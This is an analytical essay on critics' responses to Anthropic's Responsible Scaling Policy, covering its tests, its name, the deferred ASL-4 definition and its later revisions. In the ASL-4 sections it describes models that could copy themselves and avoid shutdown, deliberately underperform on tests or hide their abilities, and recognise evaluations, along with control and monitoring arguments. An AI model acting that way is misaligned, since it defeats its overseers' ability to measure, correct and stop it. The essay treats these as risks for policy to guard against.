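Reviewers had much less to examine on biological weapons and other forms of misuse, because Anthropic described a three-stage plan instead of a test. It would first work out who might attempt what kind of attack, and how, and then decide which new abilities in a model would raise the risk of that attack unacceptably above the existing baseline. Last, it would look for measurable signs that a model had those abilities or would have them after more scaling. Anthropic was starting with biology and was not yet publishing that work, though it intended to share what it safely could with companies facing similar decisions.

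Anthropic had decent reasons for the secrecy, since a detailed test for help with biological weapons could itself be useful to an attacker. It also admitted that experts disagreed about every stage, from which threats were realistic to how much extra risk was meaningful. Still, without a published threshold, outsiders could not make a table for the misuse tests like the one above for autonomy. The sixfold buffer is also hard to interpret for misuse, because it measures the distance to a threshold that Anthropic had not yet publicly set. This matters because misuse was the danger for which Anthropic most needed the stricter security.

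### What became of the rules

Most of the numbers lasted thirteen months, until Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, replaced or loosened nearly everything except the fourfold interval. The table follows the rules through Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4.

| | September 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Tests every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | Full tests after a fourfold rise or six months of accumulated improvements | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models |
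| Margin for error | Sixfold buffer | Informal forecasts of how test results will change | No numerical buffer |
| Autonomy | Passing half the listed tasks triggers ASL-3 | Ability to do a wide range of 2–8 hour software tasks prompts further tests and faster preparation | Thresholds for sabotage by AI systems and for automated research |
| Basis of the decision | Results of specified tests | A case that the model is far enough below each threshold | A published argument about the overall risk |

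Anthropic gave reasons for each of the 2024 changes. It said that testing every three months had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and that the science was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also said that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Finally, it had decided that the autonomous abilities in the original test did not require ASL-3 protections after all.

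By then Anthropic had already strayed from the old rules. It reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It also reported replacing the five placeholder tasks without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. Anthropic considered the new tasks a better measure of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. Neither lapse looks dangerous, since the delay was short and the placeholders were always going to change.

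The loss of the fixed trigger was more serious. Mowshowitz's doubts about the buffer had proved well founded, but dropping the number did not reduce the underlying uncertainty, and it left more to the judgement of Anthropic's leaders. One commenter on version 2.0 had never thought the first version really constrained the company, but had at least seen it as an attempt to tie decisions to specific test results. The commenter thought the new version had substantially weakened that link.

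The tests have since fallen behind the models in the area that now worries Anthropic most, the automation of AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

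The newer threshold requires far more than completing five tasks that an expert could finish in a day. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress in AI and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic has revised the definition more than once in 2026 and acknowledges that it has been hard to apply.

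The models may also be getting harder to test. Anthropic's August report acknowledged that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that they may have stronger hidden abilities. METR, which advised on the 2023 tests under the name ARC Evals, has questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk reporting, a dispute covered in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By 19 November Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* story. Eleven days later the company announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

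## The objection to the name "responsible scaling"

Some readers who approved of Anthropic's promises still disliked the name. James Payor, in a tweet quoted in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, liked the rest of the content but was "pretty soured" by the name. Habryka said a good part of his worry about RSPs came from the term. He had seen people redefine other terms in AI safety, including "AI alignment", and was wary of it happening again.

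Critics made three complaints about the name, often without distinguishing between them. They thought it presupposed that scaling should continue, flattered the company using it, and misdescribed the document. A new name could fix one of these problems without fixing the other two.

### What the name takes for granted

Both "The company broke its responsible scaling policy" and "The company did not break its responsible scaling policy" leave the listener with the idea that there is a responsible way to scale. Linguists call this kind of unstated assumption a presupposition. It is awkward to dispute because nobody has asserted it.

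Habryka heard three assumptions in the name and thought all of them false:

- How fast a company scales is the main thing that decides whether it is acting responsibly.
- It is clearly possible to scale responsibly, since otherwise the policy would have nothing to govern.
- An AI company should keep scaling by default.

Payor similarly argued that the name implied that there was no reason to simply stop, that responsible scaling was possible, and that the policy's basic concepts were not open to revision. Payor thought these assumptions looked like a deliberate attempt to make a halt to AI development harder to coordinate.

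In a comment on Hubinger's post, Collman argued that the phrase "responsible fishing policy" implies that people can fish responsibly and will keep fishing within some limits, and that "responsible farming policy" and "responsible diving policy" have similar implications. Since people were arguing about whether to scale at all, Collman wanted the word "scaling" removed from the title.

The analogy is good, but it counts against "responsible" at least as much as against "scaling". A government's fishing policy could be a total ban, but it would be very odd to call that a responsible fishing policy.

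The assumption about speed is the least convincing of Habryka's three, because the name doesn't imply that scaling is all that matters. But he would have much preferred frank interviews in which someone asked Anthropic's leaders why they were building a technology that they thought had a decent chance of killing everyone, which is a more basic question that a policy on how to scale doesn't answer.

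The assumption that responsible scaling is possible conflicts with the explainer from METR, which originated the idea. The explainer gives the example of an AI that could cause human extinction, or that could automate AI research and so quickly lead to an AI that could. Adequate protection might then require major scientific advances that could take a long time, and an RSP might commit the developer to pausing indefinitely. An RSP can therefore state that nobody knows how to scale responsibly past some point, but people who saw only the name would not learn this.

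Under Anthropic's policy, the company would continue scaling unless a test result stopped it, and the name accurately described this default. Anyone who objected to the default was objecting to the policy itself, so a new name would not have helped. Soares's proposal would have addressed the objection by having developers stay stopped unless they really needed to scale.

### Whether a company may call itself responsible

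"Responsible" is also a word of praise, and Anthropic applied it to itself. Habryka expected most people to take away little more than "these people say they are being responsible".

A commenter on Karnofsky's post, aysja, pointed out that Anthropic might be more responsible than a company with no policy and still not be responsible. Aysja cited Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that the technology he was developing would cause a massive catastrophe or end the human race, and would not call continuing to build it responsible. The name "responsible scaling" implied that Anthropic was responsible, while most of the arguments for RSPs supported only the comparison.

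Christiano thought a very good RSP, implemented well, might cut the risk tenfold. But he also thought this could leave a 1% risk of extinction, and that people could reasonably complain that a private company imposing such a risk was not being responsible. Someone more pessimistic might expect at least a 10% risk of global catastrophe even if every developer had a very good RSP. Campos went further and suggested that "catastrophic scaling" would be a better name when a developer could not rule out a 1% risk of extinction.

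Christiano saw some value in the name, because developers who publicly claim to be acting responsibly have to defend the claim, and critics can attack them when they can't. He thought the name would do harm if it gave people a false sense of security, either about the remaining risk of catastrophe or about social effects that the policy did not cover. The claim was open to attack in September 2023, and the reviewers attacked it. But it would only put pressure on developers, as Christiano hoped, if outsiders kept checking it.

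### What the document covers

Mowshowitz thought "scaling" was the wrong word because the policy's strongest rules were about release. In his view, no company had published anything close to a responsible policy on which models it was willing to train. He credited Anthropic with something approaching a responsible deployment policy, provided that a model was safe to create and test. The policy did contain rules for training, though how much they could constrain Anthropic was a separate dispute.

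OpenAI objected to the same word for a different reason. In its statement for the British summit, OpenAI (2023) said it avoided the term because a model's capabilities can rise dramatically without much increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. If "scaling" means only making models larger, a scaling policy would not cover those gains.

The policy's supporters used "scaling" more broadly than that. Anthropic counted better algorithms as scaling, and METR also counted better tools, prompting and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). OpenAI's objection therefore applies to the ordinary meaning of the word, not to the policy's scope. It is still a fair criticism of the title, since few readers look up the definition in a footnote.

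Habryka had a related complaint about METR's definition, under which an RSP specifies what level of capability a developer "is prepared to handle safely". Habryka replied that this is a matter of fact, and a policy can only record what the developer believes it can handle. That belief may be wrong and will probably change, which makes it a strange thing to fix in a policy.

The dialogue produced a simple fix, which was to write that the developer *claims* to be prepared. Mowshowitz called this an important nitpick. The added word makes clear that the developer's preparedness is a claim readers can dispute. METR's page still has the original wording, and AISafety.info's introductory article *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* (2025) repeated it.

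### The proposed replacements

The critics suggested at least six other names, which the table compares on the three complaints. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

| Proposed name | Proposed by | Leaves open whether to scale? | Avoids praising the company? | Fits the 2023 policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Pause Commitments | Habryka | Yes, and it mentions stopping | Yes | Partly; omits the safeguards |
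| Scaling Policy | One of the speakers in the Habryka–Greenblatt dialogue | Mostly; such a policy could forbid scaling | Yes | Partly; omits the rules on release |
| AGI Scaling Policy | Payor | Less clearly, since it names a destination | Yes | Partly; adds the goal but still omits release |
| Responsible Deployment Policy | Mowshowitz | Yes; it leaves training out altogether | No | Partly; omits the rules for training and storing models |
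| Responsible Training and Deployment Policy | Collman | No, by Collman's own fishing test | No | Yes |
| Voluntary Safety Commitments | Campos | Yes | Mostly | Yes, but it would fit many other documents too |

Collman's suggestion shows how hard it was to find a good name. It describes the document best, but it presupposes training instead of scaling. Payor's suggestion dropped the praise implied by "responsible" but kept "scaling", although Payor had complained that the old name gave no reason to stop.

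Campos wanted a name that did not imply the result of a safety test before anyone had run it, and that made clear the commitments were neither sufficient nor a good basis for regulation. "Voluntary" helps with the second aim because it means that nobody is forcing the company to comply.

Besides a new name, Habryka wanted companies to state the conditions under which they would stop scaling and later resume, so that others could criticise both. He had noticed that people expected an RSP both to predict accurately what a company would do and to bind the company to do it. He feared that companies would avoid writing down anything substantive if they could not take it back later. The name "Conditional Pause Commitments" at least let people discuss the conditions without first settling which of these the document was meant to do.

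Greenblatt agreed that this was a better term and concept, and thought it was basically what RSPs were trying to be. But he pointed out that when a developer should pause depends on the protections it already has, which the name didn't mention. Adding "including Countermeasures" would have made the name accurate but clumsy. Karnofsky's later term, "if-then commitment", comes close to solving the problem, since it contains no praise and its definition includes the safeguards as well as the trigger.

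### How much the name mattered

Greenblatt agreed that the name "responsible scaling policy" suggested false things, but said that this "doesn't seem that bad", though he might be underestimating the importance of names. He mainly wanted each company to maintain a written policy on when it would stop making its models more powerful and what protections it would have at each stage. Outsiders could then argue that the policy was inadequate, whatever its title.

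Habryka answered that he judged a concept mainly by whether it suggested true things and divided the world up sensibly. He did not expect this name to do well even if he considered only the consequences. By the end of the conversation, they agreed that the term was misleading but still disagreed about how much that mattered.

Christiano also conceded that "responsible scaling policy" might not be the right name. He cared more about the substance: the tests, the required protections, and the response if the protections were late.

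Greenblatt was probably right about how much harm the name did among the people in this debate, who read the policy closely and found its faults despite the title. But Habryka was worried about people who would only ever hear the name, and none of the reviewers offered evidence of how such people understood it.

### What happened to the term

The British government adopted most of the name in its own term, "responsible capability scaling". *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a UK government press release of 27 October 2023, presented this as a new framework that several companies were already putting into action. Adding "capability" addressed OpenAI's objection by making clear that capability was what mattered, but it didn't address Habryka's. The government described the process as a way of managing risk "as organisations scale capability", which assumes that they will.

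OpenAI chose a different name. Reviewers that autumn quoted its summit statement as saying "Risk-Informed Development Policy", and one commenter on Karnofsky's post thought "risk-informed" more honest than "responsible". A surviving copy of the statement has "Preparedness Framework" in the same sentence, and OpenAI published the document under that title in December. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, said the new name at least implied there might be something scary to prepare for. OpenAI kept the title when it revised the document in 2025.

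Google DeepMind called its document the Frontier Safety Framework. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, a larger group of companies promised to publish a "safety framework" focused on severe risks. The official text did not have "scaling" in its name. In it, the companies also promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

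People in AI safety kept using the term "RSP" anyway. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* (2024) reported the Seoul agreement with the words "AI companies agree to RSPs". On LessWrong, a commenter on *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* (2024) wanted to drop "RSP" as the general term. The commenter argued that the public and governments should judge whether scaling was responsible, and that using the title of Anthropic's own document for the whole class was confusing. The commenter preferred "voluntary safety commitments", much as Campos had.

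Another participant replied that this was too broad, because a company could promise to share incident reports, or to spend heavily on safety by 2026, without saying what would make it stop building more capable models. This participant also disliked "responsible" and suggested "iterated scaling policy" or "tiered scaling policy". The first commenter was persuaded that this group of policies needed its own name, and listed what they had in common, including an implicit assumption that AI development should continue unless someone finds evidence of danger. Habryka had objected to the name "responsible scaling" because it suggested that assumption, and by 2024 another critic of the name was using the assumption to identify the whole family of policies.

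Legislators and regulators have since chosen plainer names. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations. The document serves as its "Frontier AI Framework" under Californian law and publicly summarizes its "Safety & Security Framework" under the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI still credits METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies as an influence.

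The critics got much of what they wanted outside Anthropic, but there is little sign that their arguments caused this. OpenAI had chosen another title before Habryka and Greenblatt published their dialogue, and it gave a reason related to algorithms.

Anthropic has kept the original name through version 3.4, in July 2026. Payor had feared that the name would protect the policy's basic concepts from revision, but Anthropic has replaced many of them under the same name. The name was vague enough to still fit even after the move away from "hard commitments" that Karnofsky acknowledged in version 3.0. If Anthropic had called the 2023 document "Conditional Pause Commitments", keeping the name would have been much harder.

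## The decision to leave ASL-4 undefined

Habryka's other main complaint was that Anthropic had put off defining ASL-4, the level above the one it was preparing for. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, he and Greenblatt both called the policy an IOU for this reason. Greenblatt thought this was probably acceptable, but Habryka thought the policy was missing the most crucial decisions.

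### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic made the promise in four places, with slightly different wording each time:

| Part of the 2023 policy | What Anthropic would define | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the framework | "ASL-4" | By the time it reached ASL-3 |
| List of initial commitments | ASL-4 evaluations | Before first training ASL-3 models |
| Summary of the levels | ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign evaluations | Before training ASL-3 models |
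| ASL-3 containment measures | ASL-4 capabilities, with procedures for warning-sign evaluations | Before first training ASL-3 models |

Anthropic used "first train" to mean continuing to train a model after it had triggered an ASL-3 test, so the ASL-4 definition was due during training, before any release. Likewise, tests for ASL-5 would be due before Anthropic trained an ASL-4 model.

It is less clear whether Anthropic also promised to define the ASL-4 safeguards by then. Three of the four passages mention only capabilities or tests. The fourth, about defining "ASL-4" by the time the company reached ASL-3, could include the safeguards, since an ASL is, strictly speaking, a set of safety measures.

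The narrower reading is probably right, because under the pause procedure a level's safeguards were not due until a model approached that level. Anthropic could have met its commitment by publishing only the ASL-4 tests when it reached ASL-3 and adding the safeguards when a model approached ASL-4.

### Anthropic's early guesses

Anthropic's tentative guidance covered both the model and the safeguards. It expected an ASL-4 model to meet at least one of these conditions:

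- **Misuse:** AI has become the main source of national security risk in a major area. When security professionals talk about cyberattacks, for example, they mostly mean attacks that use AI. Anthropic also considered a test of whether releasing the model without safeguards could cause millions of deaths.
- **Replication:** The model can clearly copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely, although people could still stop it with a focused effort.
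- **AI research:** The model's weights would be a massive boost to a malicious group trying to develop dangerous AI.

The safeguards were to be much stricter than those for ASL-3. Stealing the model should be prohibitively costly for a state, even with help from a significant number of employees and from the model itself. Anthropic would also need an "affirmative case", meaning positive evidence that the model would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe. Automated systems would monitor every use of the model, including Anthropic's own, and an alarm would start a shutdown. Outside auditors would verify all of this, because a company running such a model could do great harm to everyone else.

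Anthropic thought the security would probably take new research and several years of planning. It could easily have run out of time if it had waited until ASL-3 to start, so it thought even a rough guess was useful.

### Why this level mattered most to the critics

At ASL-3, the danger came mainly from people. Anthropic reasoned that an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to survive on its own in the real world, or to get past even simple security protecting its weights. It saw only a small risk that a stolen model might spread after later improvements. ASL-4 was the first level at which the model itself might escape human control.

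Critics who worried mainly about AI takeover therefore found little in the policy about that risk. Greenblatt was not very worried about ASL-3 models. Akash, who had set out what a good RSP would contain, complained that Anthropic's plan for ASL-4 amounted to asking for trust while it kept scaling.

Greenblatt thought developers could build reasonably good tests for recognising an ASL-4 model, even if the model deliberately performed badly on them. But a developer that detects a dangerous model this way still needs an argument that using it is safe, and Habryka had no idea what a convincing one would look like.

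Greenblatt thought a developer could argue either that the model was unable to do serious harm without getting caught, which he called control, or that it was unlikely to try. He thought the science was very far from establishing this second claim for powerful systems. He was more hopeful about control, and gave a 70% chance that developers could make good control arguments for the first AI systems able to transform research. He expected control to cut the risk three- to fivefold while making the models perhaps half as useful. But control would become harder as models improved, and Habryka expected it to be much harder from the start than Greenblatt did.

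The effect of ASL-4 could thus depend heavily on what Anthropic eventually required. Greenblatt thought it quite unlikely that anyone could make a good affirmative case from a model's inner workings within five years. Requiring one would be close to a ban, but the company might be able to continue after a few years' work if it accepted an argument from control instead.

### The case for waiting

Anthropic argued that any definition of ASL-4 it wrote in 2023 would almost certainly change as it gained experience with ASL-2 and ASL-3 models. It also expected the tests to be difficult to design, because a misaligned model might know enough to hide its abilities and it would be hard to predict what a large group of models could do together.

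Hubinger gave a different reason for explicitly leaving ASL-4 undefined when he replied to Collman, who wanted Anthropic to define the higher levels immediately. He said nobody yet knew how to measure developers' understanding of a model in a way the developers couldn't game. If a policy required researchers to explain 90% of a model's behaviour according to some formula, a company could work on raising the score without learning whether the model was deceiving it.

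Zach, the commenter who had defended the policy against Akash, added that ASL-3 was almost certainly below the level at which a model could cause an existential catastrophe. On this view, the delay did little harm as long as Anthropic kept its promise to define ASL-4 before it went further.

Hubinger's argument is a strong defense of leaving the ASL-4 safety tests undefined, but it does not extend to the capability threshold or to security. He believed that developers could already test capabilities well, so the difficulty of measuring understanding was no reason to postpone the threshold. That difficulty did not apply to security either, and Anthropic's sketch of ASL-4 security was already fairly concrete.

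### The case against waiting

Collman feared that a company defining a level late would choose the strictest rules it could meet while still scaling, instead of the rules safety required. Hubinger hoped that governments would make tests of understanding mandatory once researchers had developed good ones. Collman saw this as an example of the problem, since a test can be necessary whether or not anyone knows how to pass it.

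He suggested that Anthropic set general conditions where it could not yet write precise ones, with deliberately over-cautious defaults. He thought it should relax a default only after outsiders had reviewed a compelling argument for doing so. He also wanted Anthropic to say openly that a pause might last for years, and he wanted to find out as early as possible if companies were going to reinterpret their promises under pressure.

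This is a good answer to Hubinger, because a company cannot game a default that requires it to stop. The company can still abandon the default, and Hubinger agreed that companies might continue anyway when it mattered. He said this was part of why he wanted more public scrutiny of RSPs.

Another commenter in the thread made a less demanding proposal, that Anthropic could have published tentative tests for ASL-4 and its best current plan for handling such a model, using only existing science. If Anthropic thought the plan would not make the model reasonably safe, it could have said so. Readers could then have criticised the tests and the plan, and Anthropic could still have changed them later.

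Habryka also objected to the delay because he feared that outsiders would lose their influence. He thought that by the time Anthropic had to define ASL-4, so many careers and reputations in AI safety might depend on good relations with AI companies that refusing support would no longer matter.

Greenblatt agreed this was a reasonable concern, but thought the Long-Term Benefit Trust, ARC Evals and employees who wanted a good policy would hold Anthropic to account. He also wanted people at AI companies to write down in advance what would make them resign publicly, so that they would not get used to a slow decline in standards.

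### Greenblatt's forecast

Greenblatt first asked how likely Anthropic was to write tests and safeguards for ASL-4 before a model triggered ASL-3. He then gave about a 60% chance that, within two years, Anthropic would have ASL-4 evaluations and some ASL-4 safeguards that sounded specific to him, assuming no model had triggered ASL-3 by then.

Habryka roughly agreed with the number, but thought the remaining 40% would be really bad. In that case, the policy would have won Anthropic the support of leading people in AI safety and eased the pressure on it over building dangerous AI, but the important part would never have arrived. Greenblatt advised keeping some pressure on the company until that part arrived.

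### How the promise changed

ASL-4 was still undefined when Anthropic published version 2.0 of the policy in October 2024. The company wrote that it was working on the capability thresholds that would require ASL-4 safeguards, and that it would check any model needing ASL-3 safeguards against these "forthcoming" thresholds before deploying it. The 2023 policy had required Anthropic to define ASL-4 before continuing training. Anthropic listed eleven notable changes in version 2.0 but did not mention this change of deadline.

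The thresholds arrived in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. Anthropic defined two capabilities that it expected to require ASL-4 protection of some kind:

- **CBRN-4** (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) is the ability to substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic's working definition was a model that could bring a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state bioweapons team.
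- **AI R&D-5** is the ability to dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the best models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. A model would cross the threshold if it led to two years of such growth in one year. That is 35², or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

Anthropic had still not specified most of the safeguards. For CBRN-4, it expected to need the ASL-4 standards, which it planned to define in a future update. For AI R&D-5, it required at least enough security to stop states from stealing the weights, and expected to need an affirmative case as well. It promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

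In the same version, Anthropic openly dropped its promise to define tests for each level before developing models at the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so the rule would add needless complexity. It said it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

This explanation has some merit, because a model could be very good at AI research but poor at biology, and a single number would describe it badly. Anthropic's own thresholds already mixed the levels. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher at the company (AI R&D-4) needed only ASL-3 security, but also an affirmative case, which Anthropic had reserved for ASL-4 in its 2023 sketch.

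However, the explanation is about how to group capabilities, not when to write the tests. Anthropic could have abandoned the levels and still promised to publish tests for the next set of thresholds before continuing, though that promise would have been harder to keep than a promise to reconsider a list.

### Whether Anthropic kept its word

Anthropic left the ASL-4 entries unchanged in version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025. Later that month, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in the online publication Obsolete on the day of the release, reported that the company had reached ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4, despite having promised to do so.

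An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. That answer was incomplete, because Anthropic was still promising ASL-4 thresholds in October 2024 and did not explicitly drop the old commitment until March 2025. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the thresholds. Obsolete agreed that the current policy contained general thresholds, but replied that Anthropic had also promised detailed warning-sign evaluations.

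The argument continued on LessWrong, where someone on Anthropic's side called the article's claim false, citing CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and said that the company had tested Claude Opus 4 for both. The article's author correctly answered that the safeguards for CBRN-4 were still to come, and that AI R&D-4 was the wrong threshold to cite because it corresponded to ASL-3.

The critics were less fair in accusing Anthropic of secrecy. A reader of Obsolete's article pointed out that Anthropic had recorded the change and its reasons at the end of the policy document. The version history on Anthropic's website did not clearly mention that the company had removed a promise, but Obsolete later corrected its article to say that a marked-up copy linked from that page also discussed the change.

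It was also unclear whether the deadline had arrived. Anthropic described the ASL-3 protections as precautionary and had not determined that Claude Opus 4 definitely crossed the threshold. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* wondered if this meant the company had not technically broken its original commitment.

That defence is weak because, under the 2023 policy, a triggered warning-sign test would have made the definition due even if the model was slightly below the real danger level. By 2025 Anthropic had replaced those tests, so nobody can say exactly when the old deadline would have fallen. It may have passed before March, since the promise applied to training, and Claude Opus 4 came out less than two months after version 2.1.

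Shortly before Anthropic would have had to show that it had kept its promise to define ASL-4, it rewrote the promise. It did define the ASL-4 capabilities before releasing a model under ASL-3, and it tested that model for them, but it did not put a full set of warning-sign tests into the policy. It also did not define the ASL-4 safeguards, though it had probably not promised to do so by then.

The amended policy permitted all of this, so Anthropic did not break the rules in force in May 2025. But people who had relied on the 2023 wording got less than Anthropic had offered.

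### How the forecast turned out

The two-year period in Greenblatt's forecast ended in late October 2025. Taken literally, the forecast lapsed because Anthropic had activated ASL-3 protections in May. If a precautionary activation doesn't count as triggering ASL-3, the forecast still applied and was probably wrong. Version 2.2, still in force that October, left the ASL-4 standards for a future update. Its material on security was less specific than the 2023 sketch.

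Habryka's original question, which had no time limit, has a clearer answer. Before ASL-3 became necessary, Anthropic had written thresholds for ASL-4 but not the safeguards. By that point, his fear that the important part would never materialise was half right.

In a later comment on the dialogue, Greenblatt largely stood by what he had said but said he was somewhat more cynical. He now thought it unlikely that companies would commit in advance to specific tests that were hard to cheat. He suggested that they instead commit to letting a third party examine all the relevant evidence, including internal information, and publicly state how high the risk was.

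### What replaced ASL-4

Anthropic never finished defining ASL-4. In version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic stopped building its requirements for more dangerous models around safety levels. It wrote that it could not yet specify in detail which tests or protections such models would need, and asked for strong arguments that they were safe. It also separated what it planned to do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. Most of the 2023 sketch survives in some form, but the strictest safeguards are now among the recommendations:

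| Guess about ASL-4 in 2023 | Versions 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the main national security risk in a major area | Substantial help to a state's weapons programme | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |
| Replication and survival in the real world | No threshold of its own | A threshold for AI systems with the opportunity to commit high-stakes sabotage |
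| A massive boost to AI research | Two years of average AI progress in one | The same measure, with other important research fields included in principle |
| Security against states | Required or expected, with details to follow | Recommended for the industry; Anthropic does not promise it unilaterally |
| An affirmative case for safety | Required for AI R&D-4 and expected for AI R&D-5 | Strong safety arguments recommended for the industry; Anthropic publishes risk reports |
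| Outside audits | A roughly yearly outside check of procedures | Outside review of some risk reports |

Anthropic's guesses about capabilities, in the first column, held up better than it had expected. Two of the three were recognisable in the thresholds it wrote eighteen months later, so it could probably have published provisional thresholds in 2023 without much embarrassment. The safeguards were the main difficulty. Anthropic kept security against state attackers as a goal in every version of the policy, but never made it a standard the company had to meet.

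Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, explained why. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the thresholds within about two years, and he saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state attackers by then without a pause in development or a comparable slowdown. Preparing for ASL-3 had given staff an urgent and achievable goal, but the goals for ASL-4 seemed daunting and abstract. He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the thresholds, because admitting that they had could badly damage the company, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

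Karnofsky now wanted the company's goals to be ambitious but achievable, rather than derived from what would keep the risk low. He had a serious reason for this, since an impossible requirement can distort a company's judgement about whether the requirement applies. But Anthropic still changed the requirement when it found that it couldn't meet it, which is close to what Collman had predicted.

Version 3.0 also resembles a proposal Collman made in 2023. He wanted each company to publish one policy it would follow alone and a stricter one it would follow if others agreed to do the same. Hubinger thought competition law made this impossible at the time. Anthropic's separate lists serve much the same purpose, and it has promised to follow the stricter recommendations in some situations where it can be confident its competitors are doing so too. Collman had wanted very cautious defaults to apply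 in the meantime.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic showed more integrity by officially breaking its commitments than it would have by silently breaking them later. But he thought the company had not been proactive enough about ASL-4 and had changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

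## Hedged wording, missing numbers and exceptions

The reviewers also objected to parts of the policy that Anthropic had finished. Their complaints about its wording fall into four kinds, shown here with phrases from Anthropic's 2023 text:

| Kind of wording | Anthropic's phrase | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Degree without a number | An ASL-3 model is "unlikely" to survive in the real world; access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of misuse; states cannot steal it "without significant expense" | How likely, how much and how expensive |
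| Advice in place of a promise | "Labs should" harden their security | Whether Anthropic will do so, and by when |
| An exception | "A substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency | Which emergencies count |
| Power to amend | Board approval "following consultation with" the Trust | Whether anyone else can block a change |

### Words of degree

Anthropic had called an ASL-3 model "unlikely" both to steal its own weights and to survive in the real world. Campos asked whether this meant 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He found 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 alarming, and he doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate a chance below 1 in 1,000.

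Mowshowitz put the same question in terms of "nines". A safeguard that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% has three. He hoped Anthropic meant at least three, with two as the bare minimum, but could not tell how many it meant for each step or for the overall conclusion.

If a model has a 1 in 10 chance of managing each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 1 in 100 chance of managing both. If each chance is 1 in 100, the combined chance is 1 in 10,000. But the steps are probably not independent, because a model clever enough to steal its own weights is more likely to be clever enough to survive afterwards, so the combined chance could be almost as high as the chance of a single step.

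"Substantially increase" is no clearer. IAPS pointed out that experts could easily disagree about whether a model had met that standard, and that a significant increase in risk could look very different for cyberattacks than for biological attacks.

Campos inferred from the phrase "without significant expense" that Russia or China would have a significant chance of stealing an ASL-3 model, and said he knew nobody working on RSPs who denied it. If the model were stolen, the outcome would depend on how well the thieves guarded the weights.

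One of his complaints about wording seems mistaken. He wrote that Anthropic had called the risks of misaligned AI "speculative", but in the policy Anthropic used that word for its own guesses about the higher safety levels.

### "Labs should"

In its appendix on security, Anthropic wrote that "labs should" defend their model weights and listed measures, some worded with "must" and others with "should", but it said that it committed to these "security themes". A commenter in the announcement thread welcomed the list but called the commitments merely aspirational, because they did not necessarily describe what Anthropic was doing and had no timeline or accountability.

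Another participant replied that ASL-3 itself set a deadline, because Anthropic had to have the measures ready before it scaled to models that passed the ASL-3 tests. The first commenter disagreed, reading the text as promising neither all of the ASL-2 measures now nor all of the ASL-3 measures before scaling. As evidence, the commenter cited bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws and were the one practice that outsiders could easily check. Anthropic had listed them among its ASL-2 measures but did not offer any.

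The reply was right about ASL-3. In the main text, Anthropic committed to putting the containment measures in place before training ASL-3 models, and it described the appendix as its full set of security commitments. However, Claude 2 was already at ASL-2, so any ASL-2 measures Anthropic had committed to were already due. Either it was behind on a commitment or "should" was only advice. By 2025, its ASL-2 measures included a bounty for universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards on many subjects at once.

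### Campos's comparison with standard risk management

Campos saw the vague wording as a sign that Anthropic lacked a method. He argued that in nuclear power and other dangerous industries, a company has to show that its risks are below an acceptable level, so it must first state the level. Uncertainty counts against the company, because it can rule out fewer risks when it doesn't understand a system well.

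He compared RSPs with ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guidelines on managing risk. He used ARC Evals' principles for RSPs as his main text and Anthropic's policy as an example:

| Step in standard risk management | What Campos found in RSPs |
|---|---|
| Decide how likely and how severe a harm may be | Thresholds for capabilities, with no limit on the likelihood of harm |
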